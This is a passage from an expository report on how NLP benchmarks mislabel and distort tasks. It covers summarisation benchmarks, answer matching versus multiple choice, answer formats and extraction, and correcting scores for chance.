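| Harwick will close the swimming pool for 3 months because the roof is unsafe. | No | 13 of 14 |
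| Nurses accepted a new pay offer after six weeks of talks with hospital managers. | No | 1 of 14 |
| Swimmers will get free buses to a pool in Denby. | Yes | 10 of 10 |

A program that accepts any summary with at least a quarter of its words in the text will reject the summary about nurses and accept the rest. If every false pair in a benchmark were a summary of some unrelated article, this program could score close to 100% without understanding the text. But it also accepts the summary with the wrong number. The figure 3 does occur in the text, as part of the repair cost, so the false summary has exactly the same overlap as the correct one. To reject it, a model has to work out what each number measures.

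The summary about buses is true and has perfect overlap, but it is useless as a summary because it leaves out that the pool is closing. A verification test would still count it as a match.

Errors that word counting misses may still be easy for a language model to find. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in summaries of novels. Wrong numbers were among the easiest to find, and GPT-5.2-chat caught 82.8% of them. Errors about the order of events or their causes were the hardest. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) found that models had more trouble with missing information than with unsupported content, since an omission leaves nothing in the summary to flag. Two benchmarks that each alter one fact per summary could therefore differ a good deal in difficulty.

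The amount of text a model judges at once also affects the result. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025), a detector that scored whole summaries passed most of them as sound. Checking the same summaries segment by segment caught many more of the bad ones.

Models' own mistakes make the most realistic false pairs, but people have to find those mistakes, and they often disagree. Min and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.79 on whether a summary contained a key fact and only 0.58 on whether a sentence was faithful.

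Help from a model can make the labels worse. Min and colleagues had two experts recheck a sample from an earlier dataset, UniSumEval, whose annotators had seen a language model's verdict before giving their own. About 80% of the labels were right, and 95% of the wrong ones agreed with the model. A benchmark built on such labels partly rewards models for repeating another model's errors. For their own dataset, Min and colleagues showed annotators arguments for and against each sentence, and accuracy rose to about 93%.

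Krishna and colleagues got their false pairs with little extra work by using annotators' edits to summary sentences. The version before each edit became a false example and the version after it a true one. The errors are real, and a person marked each of them. Models trained on these examples did better than models trained on 20 times as many program-generated ones, which suggests that artificial errors don't resemble real ones very closely. One possible weakness is that annotators mostly deleted words and seldom added any, so the false version is usually longer, and a model might learn to label long sentences false.

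### Tests that go by the name of summarisation

The Polish leaderboard lists psc as summarisation. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of tests, lists the data behind psc under pair classification, which is a better label.

Research on detecting unsupported statements, often called hallucinations, also uses the name "summarisation" loosely. *HALT-RAG* (2025) presents a detector, but a caption describes its precision and recall as performance on the "Summarization task". *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* puts detection accuracy under a similar heading. Both papers are plainly about detection, so these labels are unlikely to mislead anyone who reads them, but they could mislead if somebody copied the figures into a table of summarisation results.

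The most widely used example is probably "Summarization", one of eight task categories in *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for embedding models. These models turn a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They can't write text, so the category must test something other than writing summaries.

The data come from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021), which collected human ratings of machine-written summaries to find out which automatic metrics agree with people. *MTEB-French* (2024) describes the dataset as 100 news articles, each with 11 summaries by people and 16 by machines. In MTEB, the embedding model turns all the summaries into vectors, and a program scores each machine summary by its similarity to the closest human one. The benchmark reports the Spearman correlation between these scores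 and the human ratings, multiplied by 100. The result is 100 if both put the summaries in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

MTEB therefore tests whether the embedding model would make a good summary metric, as an alternative to ROUGE or BERTScore, and it does so without giving the model the article.

The scores barely separate good embedding models from bad ones. In 2022 every model scored between 23.3 and 31.6. GloVe, an old method that gives each word the same vector in every context, scored 28.9, while ST5-XXL, which had the best overall average, scored 30.1. On retrieval (finding relevant documents), ST5-XXL scored almost twice as high as GloVe.

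Two years later, *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024) compared the 25 best models with a baseline from 2021. One of them, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, scored 2.7 times as high as the baseline on retrieval and almost exactly the same on summarisation. *PTEB* (2025) reports somewhat more varied scores, from 20.4 to 38.9 across five models, again under the heading "Summarisation".

*SLMJury* (2026) used small language models to rate SummEval's summaries. The best of them, Phi-4, reached correlations with the human ratings of 0.42 to 0.62, depending on which quality it was rating, or 42 to 62 on MTEB's scale. The setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the problem lies in using similarity to measure quality rather than in noisy human ratings.

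Comparing the summary with the article doesn't help much either. In *Focus On Facts* (2026), an ordinary embedding model's similarity scores correlated at 0.21 with experts' ratings of consistency. Training the model to treat texts as similar only when they kept nearly all the same facts lowered the correlation to 0.02. A summary is supposed to leave out most of the facts, so a measure that penalises omission also penalises good summaries.

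Programming errors make the older MTEB figures harder to trust. Muennighoff posted corrected results for the e5 model in *Fix SummEval scores* after finding a problem with the test. MTEB's *Summarization* page now lists second versions of the English and French tests, which fix a bug that made the main score wrong. It's unclear how much of the flatness in the early results came from such bugs.

Later versions of MTEB treated the "Summarization" category inconsistently. Enevoldsen and colleagues cut the English benchmark to 41 tasks by dropping those whose scores they could predict from the other tasks, but they kept any task that was the last one left in its category. "Summarization" contained only one dataset, so this rule kept it. Their multilingual, European and Indic benchmarks have no summarization category.

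More accurate names are available. The documentation describes all four tasks under "Summarization" as estimating semantic similarity, and *LLM2Vec* (2024) calls the category SummEval. The old name was still in use in November 2026, when *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) listed "Summarization" among its seven task categories. That paper does explain that the term means assessing machine-written summaries against human ones, so its readers know what the score measures.

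### The trouble with scoring written summaries

The best argument for asking a model to judge a summary rather than write one is that written summaries are hard to score. Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025) kept summarisation as a writing task in *Evalita-LLM*, a benchmark for Italian, and scored it with ROUGE. They admit that such metrics still approximate human judgement poorly.

*Can one size fit all?* (2025) describes ROUGE as the share of the reference summary's words that the new summary contains, and argues that it measures similarity rather than quality. The Harwick example shows the difference. If the first summary in the table is the reference, the version with the wrong number contains 13 of its 14 words and the freely worded one contains 3. ROUGE therefore puts a false summary far above a true one. (This is the same weakness that stopped word overlap from rejecting the false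 pair.)

A single reference also shows only one way to summarise a text. *References Matter* (2025) found that summaries of the same text vary much more between people than between language models, so a good summary can easily resemble none of the references.

BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words, so it should penalise rewording less, but it can score all summaries too highly. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), all the models scored between 0.800 and 0.850. *Summarizing Speech* (2025), a survey, notes that metrics of this type have trouble judging factual accuracy and telling similar summaries apart.

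Many researchers now ask a language model to rate summaries. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant correlation between these ratings and either ROUGE or BERTScore. This is evidence against the metrics only if the ratings are right, and they may not be. Min and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more generously than other models did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own more harshly. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that simple word overlap agrees well with human judgement and language models are unreliable judges. So the metrics are useful in some cases, but it's hard to know in advance which.

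Verification avoids these problems. Each pair has one gold answer, scoring takes a line of code, and two laboratories will get the same result from the same outputs. These are good reasons to prefer it to ROUGE, but a score for judging summaries can replace a score for writing them only if models that are good at one are also good at the other.

### Whether good judges write good summaries

Min and colleagues tested this directly in English and Chinese. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B) wrote summaries and rated summaries. Each model's writing score was the average of human annotators' marks for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. Its judging score was the correlation between its ratings and the human ones, averaged over the same three qualities. The two scores correlated at 0.71, which Min and colleagues call strong.

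The published scores give a correlation of 0.71 between writing summaries and judging them, but that comes from only eight points, for four models in two languages. One of these, Llama in Chinese, was the worst at both tasks, and without it the correlation drops to about 0.2.

The separate scores for faithfulness are more useful, because faithfulness is what verification tests.

| Model | Writing, English | Judging, English | Writing, Chinese | Judging, Chinese |
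|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.4 | 0.60 | 82.7 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.0 | 0.67 | 80.3 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 86.1 | 0.61 | 78.4 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5 | 0.55 | 77.1 | 0.41 |

Llama comes last in every column, so a judging test would have identified the weakest writer. But it would have ranked Qwen first in both languages, although Claude was the most faithful writer. Results from four 2024 models are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that judging scores can identify poor writers even if they don't rank the good ones correctly.

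*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied the question with more data, though not on summaries. It had 11 models answer questions and judge other models' answers across 21 tasks, including mathematics, multiple choice and dialogue. Models that answered better also tended to judge better. But on individual questions, whether a model could answer correctly was only a weak predictor of whether it would judge another model's answer correctly.

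Part of the reason was that the judges were too lenient. Averaged over the tasks, the share of answers each judge called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. A lenient judge scores higher when more of the supplied answers are right. If the same holds for summaries, a model's verification score depends partly on the share of false pairs the designer included.

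In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), a model that revised its own medical summaries without help left in a lot of unsupported content. When a separate detector pointed out the problems, the number of hallucinations fell from about 29 to 22, and further training on the corrected summaries reduced it to 15. Good judging can clearly improve summaries, but the model that wrote these couldn't judge them well enough by itself.

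### USB and its eight names

USB, a 2023 benchmark by Krishna and colleagues, covers both writing and judging, and gives each task its own name and metric. Its eight tasks all come from a single set of annotations on 1,988 Wikipedia articles. The table compares Flan-T5-XL, which the researchers trained on each task, with GPT-3.5, which got only a prompt with a few examples.

| Task | Metric | Flan-T5-XL | GPT-3.5 |
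|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractive summarisation (in new words) | ROUGE | 32.7 | 29.8 |
| Topic-based summarisation | ROUGE | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Compressing several sentences into one | ROUGE | 44.9 | 33.2 |
| Extractive summarisation (picking key sentences) | AUC | 87.8 | 61.6 |
| Finding evidence for a summary sentence | F1 | 79.2 | 26.8 |
| Classifying a sentence as factual or not | AUC | 95.3 | 60.8 |
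| Marking unsupported spans | F1 | 64.9 | 7.8 |
| Correcting factual errors | Exact match | 35.1 | 3.3 |

AUC measures how reliably a model ranks true cases above false ones. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. GPT-3.5 was therefore not much better than chance at the task closest to summary-pair verification, while Flan-T5-XL was nearly perfect.

People then rated both models' summaries of 50 documents. On the three tasks scored with ROUGE, they mostly preferred GPT-3.5's summaries for both factuality and relevance, even though GPT-3.5 had been the worse judge of summaries. This isn't a fair test of how judging and writing summaries are related, because only Flan-T5-XL had been trained on the judging task, but a team trying to climb a leaderboard might do the same kind of training.

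ROUGE scores also favoured the wrong model. In the topic-based task, the reference summaries averaged 37 words, compared with 46 for Flan-T5-XL and 110 for GPT-3.5. Flan-T5-XL had learned to imitate the references, but people preferred the longer summaries. If USB had averaged its eight results into one summarisation score, Flan-T5-XL would have won by 58 to 30.

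## Question answering: producing an answer or choosing one

"Question answering" covers more forms than "summarisation" does. In the standard definition, the model produces the answer, but many tests with this name supply it, either alone or among wrong ones. Some tasks on pairs of texts sound like question answering but involve no answer. The table shows one question in each of the common forms.

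| Form | What the model receives | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | Which planet has the shortest day? | Jupiter |
| Span from a passage | The same question, with "Mars turns once in about 25 hours. Jupiter takes just under ten, less than any other planet." | "Jupiter", at its place in the passage |
| Yes or no | Does Jupiter have the shortest day of any planet? | Yes |
| Lettered options | The question, with A. Earth, B. Mars, C. Jupiter, D. Neptune | C |
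| Options scored by probability | The question alone; a program then measures how probable each of the four names is as the model's next words | "Jupiter" |
| Sentence pair, as in QNLI | The question and "Jupiter takes just under ten hours to turn once, less than any other planet." Does the sentence contain the answer? | Yes |
| Sentence pair, as in QQP | The question and "On which planet are the days shortest?" Do they ask the same thing? | Yes |

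Free answers and spans from a passage fit the standard definition. A passage limits the possible answers, but nobody wrote its other phrases to mislead the reader. For that reason, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, don't count picking a span as multiple choice.

Some yes-or-no questions require the model to produce an answer, while others only require it to confirm one. The natural answer to "Can penguins fly?" is "no", so the model has to produce the answer itself. In the planet example, Jupiter is already supplied and the model only confirms it. The model also confirms a supplied answer in the Polish leaderboard's dyk test.

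QNLI and QQP belong to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests from 2018. In QNLI, the model has to recognise whether a sentence answers the question, but not which words answer it. This is useful for a search engine, which has to find the right sentence before anyone can read the answer. QQP is even less like question answering. It uses pairs of questions from the website Quora and tests whether a model recognises a paraphrase. A model can match the two planet questions without any knowledge of planets, and the item would work just as well if nobody knew the answer. Both tests are easy to classify as question answering because their names contain the word "question".

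Random guessing scores about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test, 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and close to zero on a test with free-form answers.

### What the options give away

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes answering from choosing. Let Q be a question and A(Q) the set of its correct answers. In a generative test, the model receives Q and returns a response R, and the grader decides whether R belongs to A(Q). If only one string is correct, a program can compare R with it, but most questions have too many acceptable wordings to list.

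Multiple choice makes grading trivial. The model receives Q with one correct answer a and several wrong ones, w₁ to wₙ, known as distractors, and it scores only if it returns a. But this changes the task from producing a member of A(Q) to telling a apart from the distractors, which is a discriminative task.

In a third task, verification, the model judges whether a single proposed answer is correct. A model that did this perfectly could solve any multiple-choice question by checking the options one by one, but a model that only chose perfectly couldn't verify answers, because choosing relies on one of the options being right.

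Checking an answer can be easier or harder than producing one, depending on the question. If there is only one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposal against it, while someone who can only check might have to try an enormous number of candidates to find it. If there are many correct answers, producing one can be easier than checking one. A model asked for two networks with different structures can draw one with three links and one with four, but deciding whether two large networks drawn by someone else have the same structure can take far more work.

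These relations hold for perfect systems, but Chandak and colleagues found a similar pattern in real ones. They ran Qwen models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Choosing was much easier than verifying or producing, which were similarly hard. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters seemed to have nearly solved both tests when given options, but even the 32-billion-parameter models scored only about 60% without them.

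Options help partly by letting a model eliminate wrong answers. Suppose a model has learned that a day lasts 24 hours on Earth and slightly longer on Mars, and nothing about the other planets. If it also has reason to think that some planet turns faster than Earth, it can rule out Earth and Mars, guess between the other two options, and pick Jupiter half the time.

Answer options can also show a model that it has made a mistake. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen expands in a specified way, and the gold answer is 0. Without options, Gemma 3 27B answered 2.89 joules per kelvin because it calculated the entropy change of the gas and left out the surroundings. None of the ten options is 2.89, so a model given the options could detect the error and try again. It may also be able to choose the right answer without doing the physics, since 0 is the only option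 printed without a unit.

Chandak and colleagues measured how much clues in the answer options help by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question.

| Test | Guessing (%) | Options only, no question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25 | 39 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next in a scene) | 25 | 87 |
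| GoldenSwag (a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag) | 25 | 93 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 |

Several of these tests are attempts to repair older ones. In the first version of TruthfulQA, a model could often find the answer by picking the odd one out, so a later version has only one right option and one wrong one. GoldenSwag was meant to be a version of HellaSwag without its known faults. Ordinary prompting without the question works less well on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better on it. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, which makes guessing harder, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra distractors, and the classifier scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

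The origin of the distractors seems to matter a good deal. Balepur and colleagues point out that in HellaSwag people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the two differ in style. They advise producing all the options in the same way.

The classifier was trained on other items from each test, so it had learned patterns specific to that test. When the researchers prompted the same model with the options from MMLU-Pro, without this training, it scored 23%. A model that can use such clues also doesn't necessarily use them when it can read the question. Balepur and Rudinger tested this in 2024 with pairs of questions that had identical options but different answers, and found that no model's high rank was due to clues in the options. The table therefore shows how much the options in each test reveal about the answers, and a given model may use much less of that information.

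### Grading free answers by matching

Chandak and colleagues propose a method they call answer matching. The model under test receives only the question, without the options, and writes a response. A second model, the grader, then receives the question, the response and the gold answer, and decides whether the response means the same as the gold answer. The grader doesn't need to be able to solve the question, whereas a model that judges responses without a gold answer more or less does.

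They tried it first on the hardest problems in MATH, where a program can check free answers reliably and a multiple-choice version also exists. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and each grading method marked it right or wrong on every one. The researchers then compared those marks with the program's, using Scott's π, which adjusts for agreement by luck:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which two methods agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)², where m is the average share of items the two methods mark correct.

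Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions freely, and a multiple-choice test marks it correct on those 50 and 30 more. The two methods agree on 70 questions, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.70. They mark 50% and 80% of answers correct, so the mean, m, is 0.65 and the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.545. The chance-corrected agreement, π, is therefore only 0.34, although 70% agreement may seem high.

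| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Matching, with DeepSeek v3 as grader | 0.98 |
| Matching, with Qwen3 1.7B as grader | 0.97 |
| Judging without a gold answer, by DeepSeek v3 | 0.72 |
| Verifying each option separately | 0.43 |
| Choosing from all the options together | 0.26 |
| Scoring options by probability | 0.07 |

A small model that was given the gold answer graded responses better than a model about 400 times its size that wasn't. Of the errors in ordinary multiple-choice scoring, 85% were cases where the tested model got credit for a problem it couldn't solve without answer choices.

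Verifying each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching. But its π was only 0.43, so it must have credited the model with solving many problems it had not solved. Comparing only the two averages would not have revealed this.

No program can check free-form answers to MMLU-Pro or to GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 very hard science questions. Two of the researchers therefore graded by hand about 800 responses to each benchmark from GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. They kept only questions that made sense without options and had a single correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. When recent models compared responses to these questions with the reference answer, they agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Models that judged responses without a reference answer agreed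 with the graders less, mostly because they accepted wrong responses, and multiple-choice scores matched the graders' judgments even less closely.

The human graders also compared responses with the gold answer, so the study is somewhat biased towards matching. That matters little when the gold answer is correct and unique, but the study can't show how well matching works when the answer key is wrong. The filtering also removed a disproportionate number of questions on law, psychology and history. Matching works well for facts and calculations, but somebody would have to list every correct answer to questions that have several different ones. Chandak and colleagues don't recommend matching for translation or summarisation.

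Leaving out the options changed the ranking of the 17 models tested on the filtered questions, all from mid-2025 or earlier. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B dropped on MMLU-Pro, while WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped on GPQA-Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that rose had been tuned for chat, where users don't supply options. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best model got 60%. Using a different model as the matcher did not significantly change the ranking.

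Matching also cost no more than multiple choice. The total was about the same with DeepSeek v3 as the grader and could be lower with Llama 4 Scout, because models write longer responses when given options. They usually try to work out an answer first, and if it isn't on the list, they start again or go through the options one at a time. The grader's verdict is short, so it adds little to the total.

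### Showing the options together or one at a time

Multiple-choice benchmarks use two formats. In the lettered format, the prompt contains all the options and the model returns a letter. In the continuation format (the "options scored by probability" row of the first table), the prompt contains only the question. A program appends each option in turn, measures the probability the model assigns to it, usually adjusts for length, and picks the option with the highest score.

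The difference had a large effect on ARC, a set of school science questions with an Easy part and a Challenge part. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, reported that Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on ARC Challenge when the options were scored separately and 93% when they were shown together, so much of the Challenge part's difficulty came from the format. Some of the questions hardly make sense one option at a time. "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" can't be answered for "puppy" alone, because a puppy is heavier than a lizard but lighter than a horse. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort the questions, and it put 31% of ARC Challenge and 21% of ARC Easy in this category.

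Model developers had switched formats without announcing it. The reported ARC Challenge score was 57.4 for Llama 2 70B and 92.9 for Llama 3 70B, an apparent gain of 35.5 points. Borchmann tested both models both ways. With separate options the gain was 6.8 points, from 57.4 to 64.2, and with the options together it was 11.7, from 79.6 to 91.3. Most of the apparent progress came from the new format. (Developers seldom stated which one they used, so Borchmann worked it out from which of the two results came closer to the published score.)

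The same change raised Llama 3.1 70B from 48% to 89% on OpenBookQA, another science test. It also affected comparisons with people, who had seen all the options when they took these tests. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 96% on OpenBookQA when shown the options, above the human score of 92%. Scores in the older format had made models look far behind people.

Borchmann recommended showing the options in nearly all multiple-choice tests, except for yes-or-no questions and tests where the model fills a gap or continues a text. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested this more widely on 22 Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy with no worked examples in the prompt.

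| Test | What the model has to find | Lettered (%) | Continuation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Answer to a science question | 89.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer to a science question | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Answer to a science question | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer to an everyday question | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| MMLU | Answer to an exam question | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| WinoGrande | Words that fill a gap | 58.1 | 65.6 |
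| PIQA | Way to reach a practical goal | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| HellaSwag | What happens next | 34.4 | 70.8 |

Models did better with letters on tests that ask a question, but continuation worked better when the test presents an unfinished text. The second result makes sense because language models learn by predicting how texts continue. If a man has just put bread in a toaster, "takes out the toasted bread" is a likely next phrase. The results on PIQA go against Borchmann's advice to show that test's options.

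Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap by very different amounts. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with no examples and with ten.

| Test | Lettered, none | Lettered, ten | Continuation, none | Continuation, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 79.4 | 80.3 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8 | 75.5 | 45.9 | 72.3 |
| PIQA | 51.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag | 25.2 | 53.8 | 78.5 | 78.8 |

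On PIQA and CommonsenseQA, ten examples brought the weaker format to within about three points of the stronger one. The gap was still 30 points on ARC-Challenge and 25 on HellaSwag. Almost all the improvement was in the weaker format. On HellaSwag with letters, the base version of Mistral Small 24B scored 25.2% without examples, which is what guessing gives, and 74.6% with one. The first score probably measured whether the model had understood what the letters were for, and can't have measured its ability to judge what happens next.

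Lee and colleagues describe these preferences as common to all such models, but one of their results is an exception. The version of Mistral Small 24B trained to follow instructions scored higher with letters on all eight tests, including 86.3% against 80.7% on HellaSwag. So the choice of format may affect models differently if they have had this training and are large enough to benefit from it.

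They also trained a classifier to choose the better format for each question, and report average gains of about 6 to 7 points on the three tests that favour continuation. These gains are open to doubt because they say the classifier's input includes the index of the answer. If this is the index of the correct answer, the classifier could exploit any model that always picks the same letter by using letters when that letter is right and continuation otherwise. For Llama 3.1 8B on HellaSwag, this strategy would give 25% plus 78.5% of the remaining 75%, or 83.9%. The reported score is 83.6%. On PIQA, which has two options, it would give 90.6%, and the reported score is 91.0%.

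A higher score isn't necessarily a better measurement. Lee and colleagues treat the higher-scoring format as the one that shows what a model can do. But on MATH, Chandak and colleagues found that lettered options gave the highest score of any method, mainly because the model got credit for problems it couldn't solve.

### Reading the answer off the response

Lettered options are harder to score than they look. Models now usually reason in writing before they answer, so the scoring program has to find the chosen letter in that text before comparing it with the correct one.

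Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared three ways of doing so on eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. One searches the response for set phrases such as "The answer is C". Another ignores the response and picks the letter to which the model gives the highest probability as its first word. The third uses xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. People also read 1,000 of the responses and recorded the final answer in each. The table shows how well each method agreed with these readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and is multiplied by 100 here.

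| Method | Fixed answer format | No instructions on format | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set phrases | 97.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Probability of the first letter | 94.1 | 74.7 | Not applicable |
| xFinder (8B version) | 98.4 | 95.8 | 89.7 |

All three are fairly reliable when the prompt dictates the format, and less so when the model can write freely. The resulting errors can hide real differences. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection from MMLU, the search for set phrases gave the models an average of 57.7% with a fixed format and 57.6% with step-by-step reasoning, so reasoning appeared not to help. With xFinder, the average rose from 58.0% to 60.3% when the models reasoned. The search had found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned responses.

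xFinder has a weakness of its own, because it tends to find an answer where there isn't one. In one response, the model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "B. Africa". Human readers marked contradictory responses like this as having no valid answer. When Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 of them, the larger xFinder model recognised only 1.9%. Given deliberately ambiguous responses, it sometimes answered the question itself, in which case the score belongs partly to the extractor.

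The scoring method can change rankings substantially. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 models to end with "Final answer:" and their choice. They scored the responses with a program that searched for that phrase, and again with a large language model that agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tests, Qwen-3 32B's accuracy was 23.8 points lower with the program than with the language model, and its rank was 18 places lower. Almost all of that loss came from answers the program found but didn't recognise as matching the gold answer. Gemma-3 4B rose six places, though its own score hardly changed, because other models fell below it.

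Loosening the rule has a drawback too. In *PRIMETIME*, Gaere and von Wangenheim (2026) had models convert dates into a standard format, and counted a response as correct if any date in it was right. This was reasonable because they wanted to test how well models handle dates rather than how neatly they reply. But a model that gives three different dates gets full credit if one of them is right. For yes-or-no questions, they took the last "yes" or "no" in the response, and had to adjust this rule after Claude Opus 4.1 ended a response with "2037No", without a space.

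Free answers are even harder for a program to score. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that when models had to take the answer from a passage, even those that followed the format almost perfectly lost a lot of credit, often because they wrote more than the gold answer contained. Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points this way. They propose a form of answer matching that uses a small trained model with 210 million parameters. It agreed with the reference verdicts on 89.3% of responses to SQuAD's second version, compared with 72.3% for the older method, and on 98.5% for MMLU, compared with 88.1%.

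### When multiple choice is the right form

Balepur and colleagues criticise multiple choice at length but don't want to abolish it. It is cheap, objective and usable in almost any field. The obvious alternative, in which people or models rate responses to typical user requests, is difficult to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game.

They also think that multiple choice suits some abilities, such as checking objective facts and reading comprehension, which Frederick Kelly designed the format to test in American schools in the 1910s. There is also no mismatch between test and task for models that rank search results or judge other models' answers, because these models choose among supplied candidates.

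Balepur and colleagues object to using multiple choice as the standard test for tasks other than choosing an answer. It made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on a popular leaderboard for open models. By their estimate, at most 7.2% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare anything. Most people want it to write something. They also cite several studies in which models' ability to choose an answer did not match their ability to write one, so a good score on the first doesn't guarantee the second.

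Multiple choice also needs one option to be clearly the best, which is a problem for questions about everyday life. In one item, Ash retakes a failed test and does well, and the options for how Ash will feel are relieved, accomplished and proud. The gold answer is "accomplished", but people found another option more plausible. The same mismatch occurred in more than 20% of the questions in the study this example comes from.

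Multiple-choice scores are an imperfect measure even of reading comprehension. Research on human readers found that the scores partly reflected what people already knew about the subject of the passage. A language model has read far more than any student, so prior knowledge could help it even more.

Balepur and colleagues suggest two replacements. One is to remove the options and ask for a short answer, as Chandak and colleagues did a few months later. The other is to keep the options but ask the model to justify its choice. In their example, a model answers that heat, light and sound are all forms of "fuel", then explains that they are forms of energy. An ordinary test would only mark the answer wrong, while the explanation shows that the model had the relevant knowledge but picked the wrong option. But someone then has to grade the explanations, which multiple choice was meant to avoid.

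The cost argument for multiple choice has since weakened, at least for questions with one short answer, because answer matching now costs about the same. The objectivity argument holds best when the prompt fixes the answer format. Multiple choice still has the advantage that a model can't get credit for a vague response or one that names several answers, either of which a matcher might accept. Chandak and colleagues didn't test how easily a model could exploit their matcher. They suggest publishing a multiple-choice score alongside the matched one, so that a model that excels only on the matched score arouses suspicion.

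## How a mismatch distorts scores, rankings and averages

Substituted forms usually give higher scores than the standard form. Because the increase varies by model and by test, it can change the models' ranking as well as inflate their scores.

### Guessing

Part of the rise comes from guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with a probability c of being right. Its score is then s = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the usual correction for chance:

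k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

The formula (s − c)/(1 − c) corrects a score s for guessing, where c is the score expected by chance. It turns a score of 0.70 into 0.60 on a test with four options and 0.40 on a test with two. When the model writes a free answer or marks spans, c is close to zero and the score barely changes. *La Leaderboard* (2025), which ranks models on the languages of Spain and Latin America, uses c = 0 for generative tasks and c = 1/n for tests with n options. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the formula to each question separately because the number of options varies. A wrong answer then scores −1 on a question with two options and −0.33 on a question with four.

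When labels are unbalanced, 1/n is too low a value for c. If 90% of the gold answers on a yes-or-no test are "no", a model that scores 92% has a corrected score of 0.84 with c = 0.5. But a program that always answers "no" scores 90%, and with c = 0.9 the model's corrected score is only 0.20. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) sets c to the accuracy of the best constant answer.

The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that knows half the answers and can rule out two of the four options on the rest will score 75% on average, which the formula corrects to 67% instead of 50%. The formula adjusts every score on a test in the same way, so it can't change the order of the models on that test.

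### Leaving out part of the work

If a test omits part of a task, no correction for chance can put it back. The scores in this table are invented.

| Invented scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition, standard form | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Entity recognition, spans supplied | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| A second task | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Average with the standard form | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| Average with the spans supplied | 0.84 | 0.885 |

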